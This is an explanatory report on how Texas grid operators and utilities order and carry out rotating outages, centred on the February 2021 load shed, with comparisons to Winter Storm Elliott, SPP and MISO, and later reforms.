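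The share of time that a customer spends without power depends on two quantities:

share of time off = megawatts to cut ÷ megawatts eligible for rotation

In this example, customers are without power 250 ÷ 1,000, or 25 percent, of the time. Shorter turns would make outages shorter but more frequent, without changing the total time off. If ERCOT doubled its order, the utility would need 50 feeders off at a time, and customers would be without power half the time. If ERCOT ordered 4,000 MW, all 100 feeders would be off and the utility could not rotate the outages.

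Protecting more feeders also increases outage time for customers on the rest. If the utility took 20 of the 100 feeders out of the rotation because they served hospitals, customers on the other 80 would be without power about 31 percent of the time.

A real utility with a quarter of the Texas load would have many more than 100 feeders. In ERCOT's survey, utilities could rotate a little over 30,000 MW across the state on the 80,000 MW summer day. If they spread the outages evenly, a 1,000 MW cut would mean 30 minutes without power about every 15 hours, and a 10,000 MW cut would mean 30 minutes without power every 90 minutes.

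In practice, rotation is less regular than this. When a utility reconnects a feeder, heaters, refrigerators and other equipment all start drawing power at once, and this brief surge, called "cold load pickup", can trip the breaker again. Communication failures can also stop the utility from operating a breaker remotely, so it has to send a technician.

Utilities also choose how long each rotating outage lasts. The Public Utility Commission of Texas found that many transmission operators aimed for 30 minutes, but some of the larger ones had targets of up to several hours. ERCOT puts the typical target at 10 to 30 minutes for small operators and 60 minutes or more for large ones. Outages tend to last longer when ERCOT orders more megawatts shed.

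### Reporting back and restoring power

Transmission operators tell ERCOT when they have completed the cut and how many megawatts they shed, so ERCOT can check the total without knowing which customers are off. In the example above, a utility could leave the same 10 MW feeder off in every round and still report the right amount. ERCOT would have no reason to notice, although the utility's own switching records would show it.

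The utility can swap one group of feeders for another while the order stands, but it cannot reduce the total load shed. Under the ERCOT guides, utilities restore load only when ERCOT authorizes it. ERCOT has to keep the frequency stable as customers return, and it goes through the alert levels in reverse order where practical. It ends the emergency when it has enough generation to cover the shortage and rebuild its reserves, normally 2,300 MW.

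### The operators and their authority

A person on shift in a control room gives the order. NERC's standard PER-003 requires reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators to staff their real-time desks with people who have earned a NERC certificate by passing an exam. ERCOT's operating guides add training requirements and a separate certification program.

ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2004* (2025), an update to the control room manual, allows these operators to shed firm load (cut off customers) without approval from "higher-level personnel". It gives them "clear decision-making authority" and directs them to act without delay. They may also reorder, skip or add steps in the manual as conditions require.

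The main reason is speed. An operator with nine minutes to prevent a collapse, as ERCOT's had in February 2021, cannot wait for an executive to call back. The rule also protects the operator from a manager who hesitates because the outages will be unpopular. But the manual gives operators this authority to protect the grid's reliability. An executive or official who wanted a cut for another purpose would need the cooperation of the operator or of someone else with access to the controls.

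Texas law requires ERCOT to hold load shedding exercises, and ERCOT runs one each summer and one each winter. ERCOT's *2025 Winter Load Shed Training Exercise* (2025) lists the last winter session as scheduled for December 11, 2025. ERCOT's *2026 Summer Load Shed Training Exercise* (2026) describes the most recent summer session, set for July 6, 2026, as a three-hour online tabletop exercise, with half the time devoted to a scenario of falling reserves and load shedding. Participants talk through what they would do, and nobody opens a breaker. This is good practice for communication, but it cannot establish whether a utility's switching software would work in a real emergency.

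### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022, and power plants failed as demand for heating peaked. On December 23 and 24, balancing authorities in the Southeast ordered more than 5,000 MW of firm load shed in total, according to a presentation on the joint inquiry by FERC (2023) and NERC. Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems 'still likely'* quotes the inquiry's report, which gives a figure of over 5,400 MW for the morning of December 24.

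The largest cuts were in the area of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. It shed load for nearly eight hours in total, with a peak of 3,000 MW. Duke Energy's two balancing authorities in the Carolinas shed load for a combined three hours, and their peaks totaled 1,900 MW, according to Power Magazine.

The Kentucky utilities LG&E and KU ordered firm load shed in response to an energy emergency for the first time. They had lost some of their own generation, and imports and shared reserves were unavailable because neighboring systems were also in trouble. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) opened an investigation, noting that state law obliges utilities to meet their customers' demand. A state regulator can therefore investigate a cut afterwards, even if operators ordered it during a real shortage.

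Duke had never used rotating outages in the Carolinas before. They affected about 500,000 customers. South Carolina's Office of Regulatory Staff found that Duke had underestimated demand, that power it had bought did not arrive and that a software tool had failed, according to WSNW Radio's *ORS Report Reveals Causes of Rolling Blackouts Last Winter*. Julie Janson, the head of Duke Energy Carolinas, said the outages "lasted far longer than we expected", as Carolina Journal reported. When a utility loses the software that runs its rotation, staff have to reconnect feeders individually, and customers stay without power past the end of their turn until someone gets to their breaker.

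## How was the February 2021 load shed in Texas ordered and carried out?

Between 1:20 and 2:00 a.m. on February 15, 2021, ERCOT's control room gave utilities five orders to disconnect customers, totaling 10,500 MW. By 2:15 a.m. demand on the Texas grid had fallen by about that amount. ERCOT raised the total ordered to 20,000 MW that evening, and some customers stayed disconnected under its orders until around midnight on February 17.

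### Before the first order

ERCOT knew by the morning of Sunday, February 14, that it might run short of power. It asked the public to save power at 8:30 a.m., and at 9:21 a.m. it told the Public Utility Commission of Texas that it might have to declare an emergency that day. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at about 8 p.m., and the power plants met it. Demand then fell, and at 9:58 p.m. ERCOT cancelled a warning about its reserves.

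At about 10 p.m., plants began to fail in quick succession. Over the next three hours Texas lost roughly another 6,000 MW of generation, more than half because equipment froze. ERCOT's operators wanted at least 2,300 MW of physical responsive capability, their fast reserve. At 12:15 a.m. they had 2,269 MW, so they declared a level 1 alert.

The alert allowed the operators to call on customers who had agreed to have their power interrupted. They first called on a group with 30 minutes to respond, totaling 847 MW. But generators had lost another 473 MW in the previous ten minutes, and they lost 428 MW more between 12:35 and 12:54. At 1:07, with the frequency still below 59.91 Hz, the operators declared level 2. They called on a smaller group of customers with ten minutes to respond, totaling 52 MW, and then on large users that ERCOT pays to stand by as reserves. Demand fell by 423 MW over five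 minutes, and by 1:16 the frequency was back in its normal range of 59.95 to 60.05 Hz.

Turning these customers off also reduced reserves, because a customer that is already off cannot respond again. The reserve that customers provided dropped from 907 to 391 MW.

At 1:18 a generator producing 133 MW failed on a grid serving about 64,000 MW. The frequency fell by 0.031 Hz because the other plants had almost no spare output. Total fast reserves were now 1,377 MW, below the 1,430 MW at which ERCOT could declare level 3. At 1:20 ERCOT declared level 3 and began cutting off firm load.

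### Five orders in forty minutes

The table shows each order with the grid frequency and demand at the time. FERC and NERC give no reading for 2:00, so the last row uses the one from 1:57.

| Time (a.m.) | Ordered | Running total | Frequency | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz | 64,256 MW |
| 1:45 | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz | 62,690 MW |
| 1:50 | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz | 61,469 MW |
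| 1:55 | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz | 61,583 MW |
| 2:00 | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW | 59.689 Hz (1:57) | 60,454 MW (1:57) |

The first order seemed to work, as the frequency was 60.001 Hz at 1:26, and ERCOT waited until 1:45 before ordering more load shedding. In the ten minutes before that second order, however, the grid lost over 1,500 MW of generation. Five more generators, totaling 1,712 MW, failed or ran down to zero output between 1:44 and 1:49. The second order, for 1,000 MW, was too small to make up for these losses, and the frequency fell by about 0.3 Hz in five minutes.

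At 1:51 the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz. If it stayed there for nine minutes, relays would disconnect about 17,000 MW of generation. It reached its lowest point, 59.304 Hz, at 1:54. *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event* (Magness, 2021), the slides that ERCOT's chief executive presented to its board nine days later, puts the low at 59.302 Hz. Both figures are just above 59.3 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins. A few relays tripped anyway, disconnecting about 276 MW of load, although the recorded frequency never reached their setting.

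The frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz at 1:55, after 4 minutes and 23 seconds below it. ERCOT gave its largest order of the night in that same minute, but utilities could hardly have carried it out so fast. The recovery probably came from the earlier orders taking effect, with some help from the automatic relays.

The widely repeated claim that Texas was "4 minutes and 37 seconds" from collapse comes from subtracting 4 minutes and 23 seconds from nine minutes. In written answers to Congress, Magness (2021), *Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, described this figure as the time operators had to correct the frequency. The City of San Antonio's *Community Emergency Preparedness Committee Report* (2021) puts the grid "within seconds" of a system-wide failure, which does not fit the relay settings.

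Nobody can be sure that the whole grid would have gone dark if the time had run out. Losing another 17,000 MW would have sharply lowered the frequency, and automatic load shedding would have begun to cut off customers in large blocks. Magness told Congress it was "not clear" that this would have stopped the collapse on such a stressed grid. FERC and NERC considered a related case, in which the failure of one large unit while reserves were low triggered the first automatic block, about 5 percent of demand. They warned that the sudden cut could send the frequency too high or raise local voltages enough to trip more generators. They wrote that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

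The danger had passed by 2:02, when the frequency rose above 60 Hz, even though seven more generators had lost 1,165 MW in the previous five minutes. By then ERCOT had ordered utilities to cut slightly more load than necessary. The frequency overshot to 60.094 Hz at 2:09, and by 2:30 ERCOT had told utilities to reconnect 1,500 MW, leaving 9,000 MW of load off.

Operators could manage the load shed by telephone because the generation failed in many small pieces. Inertia also stayed above 254 gigawatt-seconds, more than twice ERCOT's operating minimum.

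### How quickly the utilities complied

ERCOT ordered 8,500 of the 10,500 MW between 1:50 and 2:00. Demand barely changed for the first five minutes. Compared with 1:50, it was down by about 1,000 MW at 1:57, 3,300 MW at 2:02 and 6,700 MW at 2:09. By 2:15 it was 10,745 MW lower than an hour earlier. Utilities thus took several minutes to start, then disconnected roughly a sixth of the state's demand in about 15 minutes.

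The 10,745 MW total is good evidence that the utilities as a group followed ERCOT's orders, as is the grid frequency, which would not have recovered otherwise. The total does not show that each utility cut its exact share, because some of it came from customers who had volunteered and from automatic relays, and ice was also bringing down local lines.

ERCOT split every order among utilities by fixed percentages. According to Magness's slides, Oncor's share was 36.01 percent, CenterPoint's 24.83 percent, San Antonio's CPS Energy's 6.79 percent and Austin Energy's 3.71 percent. When the order stood at 20,000 MW, Oncor had to keep about 7,200 MW disconnected, CenterPoint about 4,970 MW, CPS Energy about 1,360 MW and Austin Energy about 740 MW. The percentages used in February differed slightly from those the Public Utility Commission later published for 2021.

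CenterPoint Energy started its outages "immediately following" ERCOT's directive, according to its statement that day, *Electric Reliability Council of Texas declares statewide power generation emergency*. It told customers to expect interruptions of 15 minutes to more than an hour. Secure the Grid's *TRE Region OE 417 Data for February 2021* (2021), a copy of incident reports that utilities file with the US Department of Energy, lists a cut of 4,966 MW in Harris County, where Houston is, affecting 1.39 million customers. That figure is exactly 24.83 percent of 20,000 MW, so it looks like CenterPoint's assigned share at the peak and is weak evidence of how much the company actually disconnected.

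Austin Energy switched off about 200,000 customers at around 2 a.m., according to *Storm deals heavy blow to Austin Energy, other utilities* (Clifton, 2021), published the next day. Its general manager, Jackie Sargent, later told the public, according to the Austin Monitor, that the utility had to shed more than 700 MW, compared with 158 MW in a 2011 freeze. Sargent apologized for the length of the outages even though ERCOT had ordered them.

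In San Antonio, CPS Energy announced at 2:55 a.m. on February 15 that rotating outages had begun and that it was "required to participate" (*Update as of Monday, February 15, 2021, 2:55 AM*, 2021). By 11 p.m., 287,258 of its customers had no power, most of them because of the deliberate cuts, according to its *Update as of Monday, February 15, 2021, 11:00 PM* (2021). A CPS Energy official named Garza told the San Antonio Report that when ERCOT tells the utility to shed load, "we're obligated to do it."

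Garza was describing a legal duty, but the utilities could also see that the emergency was real. Frequency is practically the same everywhere on a connected grid, so from about 1:45 any utility in Texas could tell from its own instruments that the system was in trouble. We can therefore infer little from their compliance about how they would treat an order with no visible cause.

When ERCOT gave the first order, the frequency was 59.944 Hz, only just outside its normal range, and the case for cutting customers rested on ERCOT's count of its reserves. ERCOT later found that some of the companies representing generators had not been updating their reserve figures promptly. The utilities shed load when ordered, as they were supposed to. Waiting to check the figures would have been reckless that night, but acting without checking means that a mistaken or dishonest reserve figure could also get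 customers disconnected.

### Quantities, circuits and one executive's house

None of these orders told a utility whom to disconnect, as Magness confirmed to Congress. Utilities could only approximate the amount ordered, because they switch whole circuits. KUT (2021), Austin's public radio station, gave the example of a utility that must cut 1 MW but whose smallest circuit carries 1.5 MW, so it has to cut an extra 0.5 MW, or about 100 homes. Austin Energy has been dividing its circuits into smaller ones to come closer to the amounts ERCOT orders. With smaller circuits, fewer other customers would lose power if someone wanted to cut off a particular address.

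About 40 percent of Oncor's customers kept their power, many because they shared a feeder with a hospital or a 911 call center. Oncor's chief executive, Allen Nye, told the Texas Senate that he woke up to find the lights on at home, although his house was not near any critical facility. According to CBS News' *At Texas Capitol Hearing, Oncor CEO Explains Whose Lights Stayed On*, he then called the company and told it to cut the power there, which also affected his neighbors.

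During the emergency, a utility executive could choose an address and have it disconnected with a phone call, without ERCOT having any role in the choice.

Nye told senators that about 1.3 million Oncor customers lost power, some 140,000 of them because of iced lines. Oncor had planned to rotate short outages among customers, but the load-shed orders soon grew too large to allow this.

### From 10,500 MW to the last order

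The shortage lasted three days, although the night's emergency was over in less than an hour. Plants kept failing through Monday while demand for heating rose. By about 7 p.m. on February 15, ERCOT had ordered utilities to shed 20,000 MW of firm load. It estimated that demand would have peaked at 76,819 MW without shedding, so at the worst point utilities were cutting about a quarter of what Texans would have used.

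*Update on Winter 2021 Event* (Henry, 2021), a presentation by a director at Texas RE, describes the load shed orders day by day. At the end of Monday, 19,500 MW was still off. On Tuesday some plants returned and others broke down, and the ordered load shed moved between 15,000 and 19,500 MW. ERCOT had begun restoring load early that morning but had to stop at 6:46 a.m., when the neighboring grid operator SPP cut the power it was sending to Texas. Warmer weather on Wednesday allowed ERCOT to reduce the load shed steadily.

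Fast reserves were below 1,430 MW for a total of about four and a half hours on Monday, just under two hours on Tuesday and 42 minutes on Wednesday. Even with millions of people disconnected, ERCOT at times lacked the reserves to cover another large failure. From Monday to Friday, its control room handled more than 16,500 calls with generators and utilities, compared with the usual 5,000 a week.

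At 11:55 p.m. on Wednesday, February 17, ERCOT told utilities to restore all remaining load. That was 70 hours and 35 minutes after the first order, which matches the 70.5 hours in Magness's slides. According to the same slides, ERCOT cancelled its last outage orders at 12:42 a.m. on February 18, so some accounts give that as the end. CPS Energy ended its controlled outages "as authorized by ERCOT", according to Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio's Controlled Blackouts End, Thousands Still Without Power* (2021).

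Some customers remained without power after the orders ended because crews still had to repair lines damaged by ice and reconnect some circuits by hand. Large industrial plants also took time to return. CenterPoint Energy says it restored about 1.3 million customers in one 24-hour period.

ERCOT stayed at level 3 until Friday morning, more than a day after it stopped ordering cuts. One reason was to keep the wholesale price at the legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, where the Public Utility Commission had set it during the emergency. ERCOT kept that price in place partly to encourage large industrial customers to stay disconnected without an order naming them.

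Much less load was shed during the 2011 freeze. Magness's slides list a maximum order of 4,000 MW, 7.5 hours of shedding and a lowest frequency of 59.58 Hz. Magness said utilities could still switch groups of customers off and on in turn that year because the amounts were manageable (S&P Global, 2021).

### How much generation was missing

Published figures for the lost generation range from 34,000 to more than 52,000 MW. They do not all measure the same thing, although people often quote them as if they did.

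ERCOT first announced that unavailable generation had peaked at 52,277 MW, or 48.6 percent of its installed capacity. T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event* reports that ERCOT lowered its estimate of the peak to 51,173 MW on April 6, after generator owners had answered its questions. Three weeks later, ERCOT corrected the seasonal capacity of some generators and raised the estimate to 52,037 MW.

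FERC and NERC count 47,744 MW of unavailable generation at the peak, which they place on Monday afternoon. They included only generating units of at least 75 MW. ERCOT's two April reports put the peak at about 8 a.m. on Tuesday.

All four figures use nameplate capacity, a generator's maximum output as rated by its manufacturer. This exaggerates the loss from wind and solar. If a 100 MW wind farm would have produced 20 MW in that day's weather, its failure counts as 100 MW even though the grid lost only 20 MW. About 15 percent of ERCOT's total came from plants that were already out before February 8, when ERCOT issued its first formal notice about the cold.

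FERC and NERC calculated that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable from 7 a.m. on Monday to 1 p.m. on Wednesday, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand. This figure, which they based on expected output adjusted for the season and the weather, is the best one for understanding the load shed.

### The smaller orders in SPP and MISO

The same cold reached SPP and MISO. Over four days, an average of 20,000 MW of SPP's expected generation was unavailable, about 46 percent of its highest demand that week. That was proportionally almost as bad as the loss in Texas, yet SPP shed firm load for a total of four hours and twenty minutes, and its largest cut was 2,718 MW.

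Imports accounted for much of the difference between ERCOT and its neighbors, SPP and MISO. ERCOT could import at most 1,220 MW, over special links to neighboring grids. SPP and MISO belong to the much larger Eastern Interconnection and could draw power from states farther east, which had escaped the worst of the cold. Flows from the east into the two areas peaked at nearly 13,000 MW on February 15, and SPP's own imports reached 6,457 MW that morning. SPP also had more installed capacity relative to its demand than ERCOT did.

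SPP shed load when it lost those imports. Just after noon on February 15, it ordered a 610 MW cut that lasted about an hour. Early the next morning, MISO lost a major line and, to protect the others, began to curtail about 4,300 MW of power flowing to SPP. SPP ordered 1,359 MW of load shed at 6:44 a.m. and the same amount again at 7:18, reducing its exports to Texas each time. The first export reduction came two minutes before ERCOT had to stop restoring its own customers. SPP reconnected everyone by 10:07.

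That evening, MISO ordered its only load shed for a shortage of energy. It could send at most 3,000 MW from its northern area to its southern one, and at 5:50 p.m. it asked the neighboring operators to raise that limit to 3,700 MW. They studied the request and refused at 6:10 because their own lines would have overloaded. At 6:40 MISO ordered 700 MW of load shed in the south, and by 8:41 it had ordered all of it restored.

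The national total of 23,418 MW is the sum of the peaks under these orders (20,000, 2,718 and 700 MW), which came at different times. Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather*, an early NERC presentation, gave different figures of 3,443 MW for SPP and 1,430 MW for MISO.

The total also leaves out about 2,000 MW that MISO shed, at different times, to relieve overloaded lines. Before dawn on February 15, after ice had knocked out two lines, MISO ordered 800 MW of load shed in two steps in a part of eastern Texas that depended on a few connections. The next morning it ordered 1,000 MW shed in western Louisiana.

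In one much smaller cut, at 6:52 a.m. on February 16, MISO and a local transmission operator shed 140 MW to relieve overloads on particular equipment. Some individual data centers now draw that much. An order this small and local comes far closer to singling out a customer than ERCOT's statewide orders did, although the overloaded equipment determined where power had to be cut.

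## Why did the Texas outages stop rotating, and whom did they hit?

The outages rotated as planned for about an hour on February 15, 2021. Oncor later told the city of Stephenville, southwest of Fort Worth, that at first it had "no issues" switching feeders off and on in turns of 15 to 30 minutes. The rotation then stopped, and some Stephenville residents went up to 84 hours without power. A committee of local officials could not find anyone in town whose outages had rotated. People had either kept power throughout or lost it for many hours or days, according to the City of Stephenville's *Summary Report* (2021), which includes Oncor's written answers.

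### How the utilities ran out of circuits

A utility can rotate an outage only if it has other feeders that still have power and that it is free to turn off. In ERCOT's 2021 survey, Texas utilities could shed 26,323 MW on a cold winter day without turning off protected feeders. At the peak, ERCOT ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding, 76 percent of that amount. Even if the utilities had spread the outages equally across unprotected feeders, customers on those feeders would have been without power for about 95 minutes for every 30 minutes with it.

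Some utilities had much less room to rotate outages than others. The peak order came to about 26 percent of the demand ERCOT expected without any cuts, and at least one utility in the survey could shed only 27 percent of its load on a summer day. Such a utility would have had to turn off nearly every eligible feeder and leave it off.

The cold made this worse because each feeder that Oncor restored after a long outage drew more power than usual, an effect called cold load pickup. Oncor had to disconnect other feeders to compensate, so customers on those feeders stayed off longer and their houses were colder by the time power returned. Oncor was also taking feeders off the rotation list as it learned that they served critical facilities. In *Short Supply & Winter Storm Event Outreach* (2021), a set of slides for local officials, Oncor said it had to shed about five times as much load as in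 2011 and called short rotating outages "impossible".

In San Antonio, CPS Energy relied on software to rotate the outages. The utility has about 600 circuits, according to Texas Public Radio's *Almost Half Of San Antonio Lost Power During Winter Storm* (2021). It reserved some for frequency protection, excluded others that served hospitals, fire and police stations and military bases, and planned to rotate the rest in outages of 10 to 15 minutes. The City of San Antonio committee found that the utility used 274 circuits to meet its share of the order. When the software restored a circuit, the surge in demand tripped it again. Staff later had more success restoring circuits by hand.

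Austin Energy had expected to give customers 15 minutes of power followed by 10 minutes without, according to the American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding*. But ERCOT's orders to shed load sometimes came only half an hour apart, and the utility soon ran through its prepared list of circuits to disconnect. The utility could not easily disconnect the downtown network, so it asked businesses there to use less power, and many did. According to the Austin Monitor, the utility's general manager told the city council that rotating the outages would have endangered hospitals and public safety facilities.

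Utilities then started disconnecting the circuits they had reserved for automatic load shedding. King, Rhodes and colleagues (2021) found in a University of Texas report, *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts*, that utilities manually disconnected more than 1,000 circuits that had automatic relays, and possibly more than 2,000. Only two or three dozen circuits had tripped automatically.

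Rotation worked where utilities were ordered to shed less load. Lincoln Electric System in Nebraska, under orders from SPP, shortened its rotating outages from two hours to one so that customers would not get as cold.

Five former members of the Public Utility Commission of Texas blamed the size of the circuits. A CPS Energy circuit serves roughly 1,500 to 3,000 homes and businesses, so protecting one hospital can keep the power on for a whole neighborhood. The former commissioners wrote that once utilities had protected the circuits with critical facilities, they had no electricity left for the other circuits and cut them all. Their report, *Never Again*, quoted in E&E News' *Texas grapples with gas, grid failure behind winter blackout* (2021), recommended making both kinds of circuit smaller.

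### How load shedding reduced the gas supply

Natural gas is the leading fuel for power plants in Texas, and much of the equipment that produces and moves the gas runs on electricity. King and colleagues note that remote processing plants, which clean the gas before it enters a pipeline, used to generate their own power, but newer ones often depend on the grid.

Some gas sites were at risk of losing power even before the first order to shed firm load. Shortly after midnight, ERCOT had told customers it pays to disconnect in an emergency to do so. About 67 of the electricity meters in that program belonged to sites in the fuel supply chain for power plants, according to King and colleagues. Alison Silverstein, the consultant who wrote *Never Again*, told E&E News that it was "grossly duplicitous and irresponsible" for gas companies to sign up critical sites for such programs.

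At 1:20 a.m. utilities began cutting power to feeders, some of which served wells, processing plants and compressors. Sites without backup generators stopped working, and less gas reached the pipelines. Gas-fired power plants that could not get enough fuel reduced their output or shut down. ERCOT then had less electricity to distribute, so it had to keep more customers without power, including some gas sites.

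The utilities did not know they were doing this. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on any utility's list of critical loads. Oncor had 35 gas facilities on its list before the storm and added 168 during it. Its count had reached 795 by July, according to E&E News. The count at AEP Texas rose from 11 to 171, and at Texas-New Mexico Power from 2 to 177.

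The electricity and gas industries blamed each other. Oncor's Liz Jones told state regulators that gas companies had not always filled in the form for critical customers and were not required to. Todd Staples, head of the Texas Oil and Gas Association, replied that, according to the form's own wording, it was not meant for "field services". FERC and NERC thought this wording could have deterred gas producers from applying, even for important sites.

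Oncor eventually restored power to the gas fields without waiting for a complete list. Its chief executive, Allen Nye, told legislators that his chief operating officer had called and said, "I'm just going to turn on the Permian and see what happens." The Permian Basin, in West Texas, produces about half of the state's gas. The Texas Tribune's *Paperwork failures worsened Texas blackouts, sparking mid-storm scramble to restore critical fuel* (2021) reports Nye's account.

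### How much of the gas shortage came from load shedding

FERC and NERC attributed 58 percent of the fall in gas production between February 8 and 20 to the weather. This figure covers frozen equipment, wells that companies shut to protect them, and icy roads that kept crews away. They attributed 23.5 percent to loss of electricity, though another passage of their report gives 21.5 percent.

Loss of electricity includes outages from power lines that the storm brought down and from feeders that utilities opened on purpose. FERC and NERC could not separate the two and called the extent of the outages due to load shedding "unknown". Judging roughly from their figures, load shedding directly caused less than a quarter of the production decline, and probably much less, because some gas sites lost power before the first order to shed load.

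The daily figures support the same conclusion. Loss of electricity accounted for 18.1 percent of the decline in gas production in the 24 hours from 9 a.m. on February 14, and ERCOT ordered no load shed in the first 16 of those hours. On February 17, when production was lowest, the share was 21.6 percent. The share rose only a little after load shedding began, but production had fallen much further by then, so even the same share would have meant more lost gas.

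King and colleagues followed 27 processing plants in the Permian Basin. Their combined output began to fall before February 14, then dropped from about 1.4 billion cubic feet a day to 0.257 billion on February 16. Eight of the plants were producing nothing on February 15, and 18 were producing nothing by February 17. King and colleagues blamed the weather for the early decline and thought load shedding might explain part of the drop between February 14 and 15.

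Fuel shortages reduced output from CPS Energy's gas-fired plants in San Antonio by 143 megawatt-hours on February 14, 3,144 on February 15 and 10,695 on February 16, according to the City of San Antonio committee. A feedback loop between gas and electricity would produce these rising losses, but so would wells freezing over several days.

The timing suggests that load shedding did not cause most of the trouble. Of the gas-fired generating units with fuel supply problems, 60 percent had already failed or lost output because of them before any firm load was shed. Across Texas and the neighboring areas, frozen equipment at the power plants themselves caused 44.2 percent of generator failures and reductions, compared with 27.3 percent for gas supply problems. Some people in the gas industry put more of the blame on the loss of gas supply. James Cisarik, then chairman of the Texas Energy Reliability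 Council, told legislators that keeping the gas supply on would have limited the crisis to "minor disruptions", though he may not have meant that load shedding caused most of the trouble.

Better records might have settled the question. Gas producers report their output by the "gas day", which runs from 9 a.m. to 9 a.m., so FERC and NERC could not separate output before load shedding began from output after it. No one had a complete list of gas sites to compare with the utilities' switching logs. E&E News reported that the University of Texas team asked for data on critical customers but did not get it.

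### Cuts that hit the wrong customers

Utilities also disconnected water pumps by mistake, as they had gas sites. CPS Energy cut off circuits that powered pumps for the San Antonio Water System, and it protected those circuits only after someone told it what they powered. As much as 30 percent of the city lost water, partly because of burst pipes. In Stephenville, a pumping station lost power for hours, and the city said it came within two hours of losing its water service and fire protection.

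Utilities also disconnected some of the backup generators that ERCOT pays customers to run in an emergency. These generators were supposed to send roughly 300 MW to the grid in the early hours of February 15, but they delivered less than half of that. Some had run out of fuel, and others could not deliver because a utility had turned off the circuit that connected them to the grid.

These mistakes all happened because operators often did not know what the customers on a feeder did. They could see how much power the feeder was carrying and could open its breaker in seconds, but their lists of critical customers depended on what those customers, or a city, had told them. A utility could easily disconnect a feeder to cut off one building and learn only afterwards that it also served a water pump.

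### Deaths, and who lost power for longest

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, according to FERC and NERC. The American Public Power Association counts 4.3 million customer accounts without power at the height of the outages, and the Texas Tribune counts 4.9 million in all. One account usually serves a whole household, so the number of people affected was probably well above 4.5 million.

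FERC and NERC reported at least 210 deaths, based on the count as of July 2021, and linked most of them to the power outages. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning, and medical conditions worsened by the cold. The Texas Department of State Health Services later raised the official count to 246.

Some estimates of the death toll are as high as 700, according to Urgent Communications' *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. Figures this high come from excess mortality calculations, which compare all deaths in the period with the number normally expected. This method can count a heart patient whose death certificate does not mention the cold, but it also counts deaths unrelated to electricity, such as those on icy roads, and it has a wide margin of error. Neither method can show how many people would have lived if the outages had rotated. The former commissioners thought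 the number was substantial because many houses fell to freezing temperatures during outages that lasted for days.

Many people suspected that utilities had cut off poorer neighborhoods for longer, and the evidence conflicts. In San Antonio, the city's committee examined a map of the total hours each circuit was off. The hours were clearly unequal, but the committee found it "hard to support" the claim that disadvantaged areas had fared worse. The longest and most widespread outages appeared to be in the north and northwest, and CPS Energy never cut power to large zones in poorer areas. The committee added that a shorter outage could still do more harm in an old, badly insulated house.

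*Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* reached a different result for Harris County, where Houston is. It took a fall in population activity to very low levels as a sign of severe outages, and found this in 106 of 786 census tracts.

| Median across census tracts | Hardest-hit tracts | All of Harris County |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | $40,853 | $56,429 |
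| Black residents | 20.43% | 12.01% |
| Hispanic residents | 43.58% | 38.01% |

The researchers concluded that the managed outages were socially unequal. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that the storm and the outages together hit poorer and minority areas harder. They inferred outages from low activity, which cannot distinguish a feeder that CenterPoint opened from one that ice brought down. San Antonio's committee had a better measure, the actual hours each circuit was off, but it judged the pattern by eye and ran no statistical test. The two cities also have different utilities and circuits, so both findings could be right.

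Neither study shows that anyone chose neighborhoods by income or race. Paul Barham, a CPS Energy executive, said lower-income areas "were absolutely not targeted" and that the software had worked from a list of circuits chosen in advance. But such a list can unintentionally produce unequal outages, because it favors people who live near a hospital or police station. KUT reported the same divide in Austin, where many residents were cold for days while neighborhoods on "critical" circuits never lost power.

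### Registering gas sites

As a first step, in March 2021 the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, removed the words about field services from the application form and opened it to production, processing, storage and pipeline sites.

Senate Bill 3, which took effect on June 8, 2021, required the Railroad Commission and the Public Utility Commission to write rules for designating critical gas facilities, and allowed them to designate only facilities that are prepared to operate in a weather emergency. This gives gas companies a reason to protect their equipment from the cold, which matters because a frozen well cannot supply a power plant even if the well has electricity. The law also created a committee to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas sites that feed power plants, and required the Public Utility Commission to examine whether utilities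 had followed their load shedding plans. In a later status report, the Public Utility Commission said the committee had met every month since August 2021.

The federal counterpart, the gas and overlap provisions of EOP-011-4, does not bind anyone until April 2027.

Each feeder that a utility protects for a registered site lengthens the outages on the rest. If Oncor protected every feeder that served one of its 795 sites, it could recreate the shortage of circuits that ended the rotation in 2021. Liz Jones of Oncor raised this problem with the regulators and asked which wells mattered most if the utility could not keep them all on. Ranking gas sites by how much fuel they supply to power plants would help more than listing more of them.

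### Smaller circuits

Smaller circuits would let utilities keep power on for critical customers without also keeping it on for everyone around them. KUT's *Austin Energy says it's trying to better target who gets power shut* (2021) describes a device called a sectionalizer, which can split a circuit of 100 homes into two sections of 50 so that the utility can turn off either one. Austin Energy said it had doubled the number of circuits in the city over the previous decade. Its general manager told KVUE, a local television station, that it had also altered some circuits so that it could keep a hospital on while cutting power to the homes around it.

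The City of Austin said these changes were meant to make more of its load available for rotation, and they should. But Austin Energy had also divided its circuits after the 2011 freeze, and it still ran out of circuits to rotate in 2021. Sidney Jackson, the utility's deputy general manager, told KUT that whether Austin was now better prepared for a similar storm was "a very complex question".

San Antonio's committee recommended that CPS Energy make its critical circuits smaller, move ordinary customers off them and upgrade the rotation software. Barham agreed that significant improvement would probably require technology to disconnect parts of a circuit, but said this was "probably much further down the road".

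### What has happened since 2021

Texas has not had another grid-wide blackout like the one in 2021, according to a University of Houston guest column. Nobody has therefore tested the new lists and smaller circuits against an order close to 20,000 MW.

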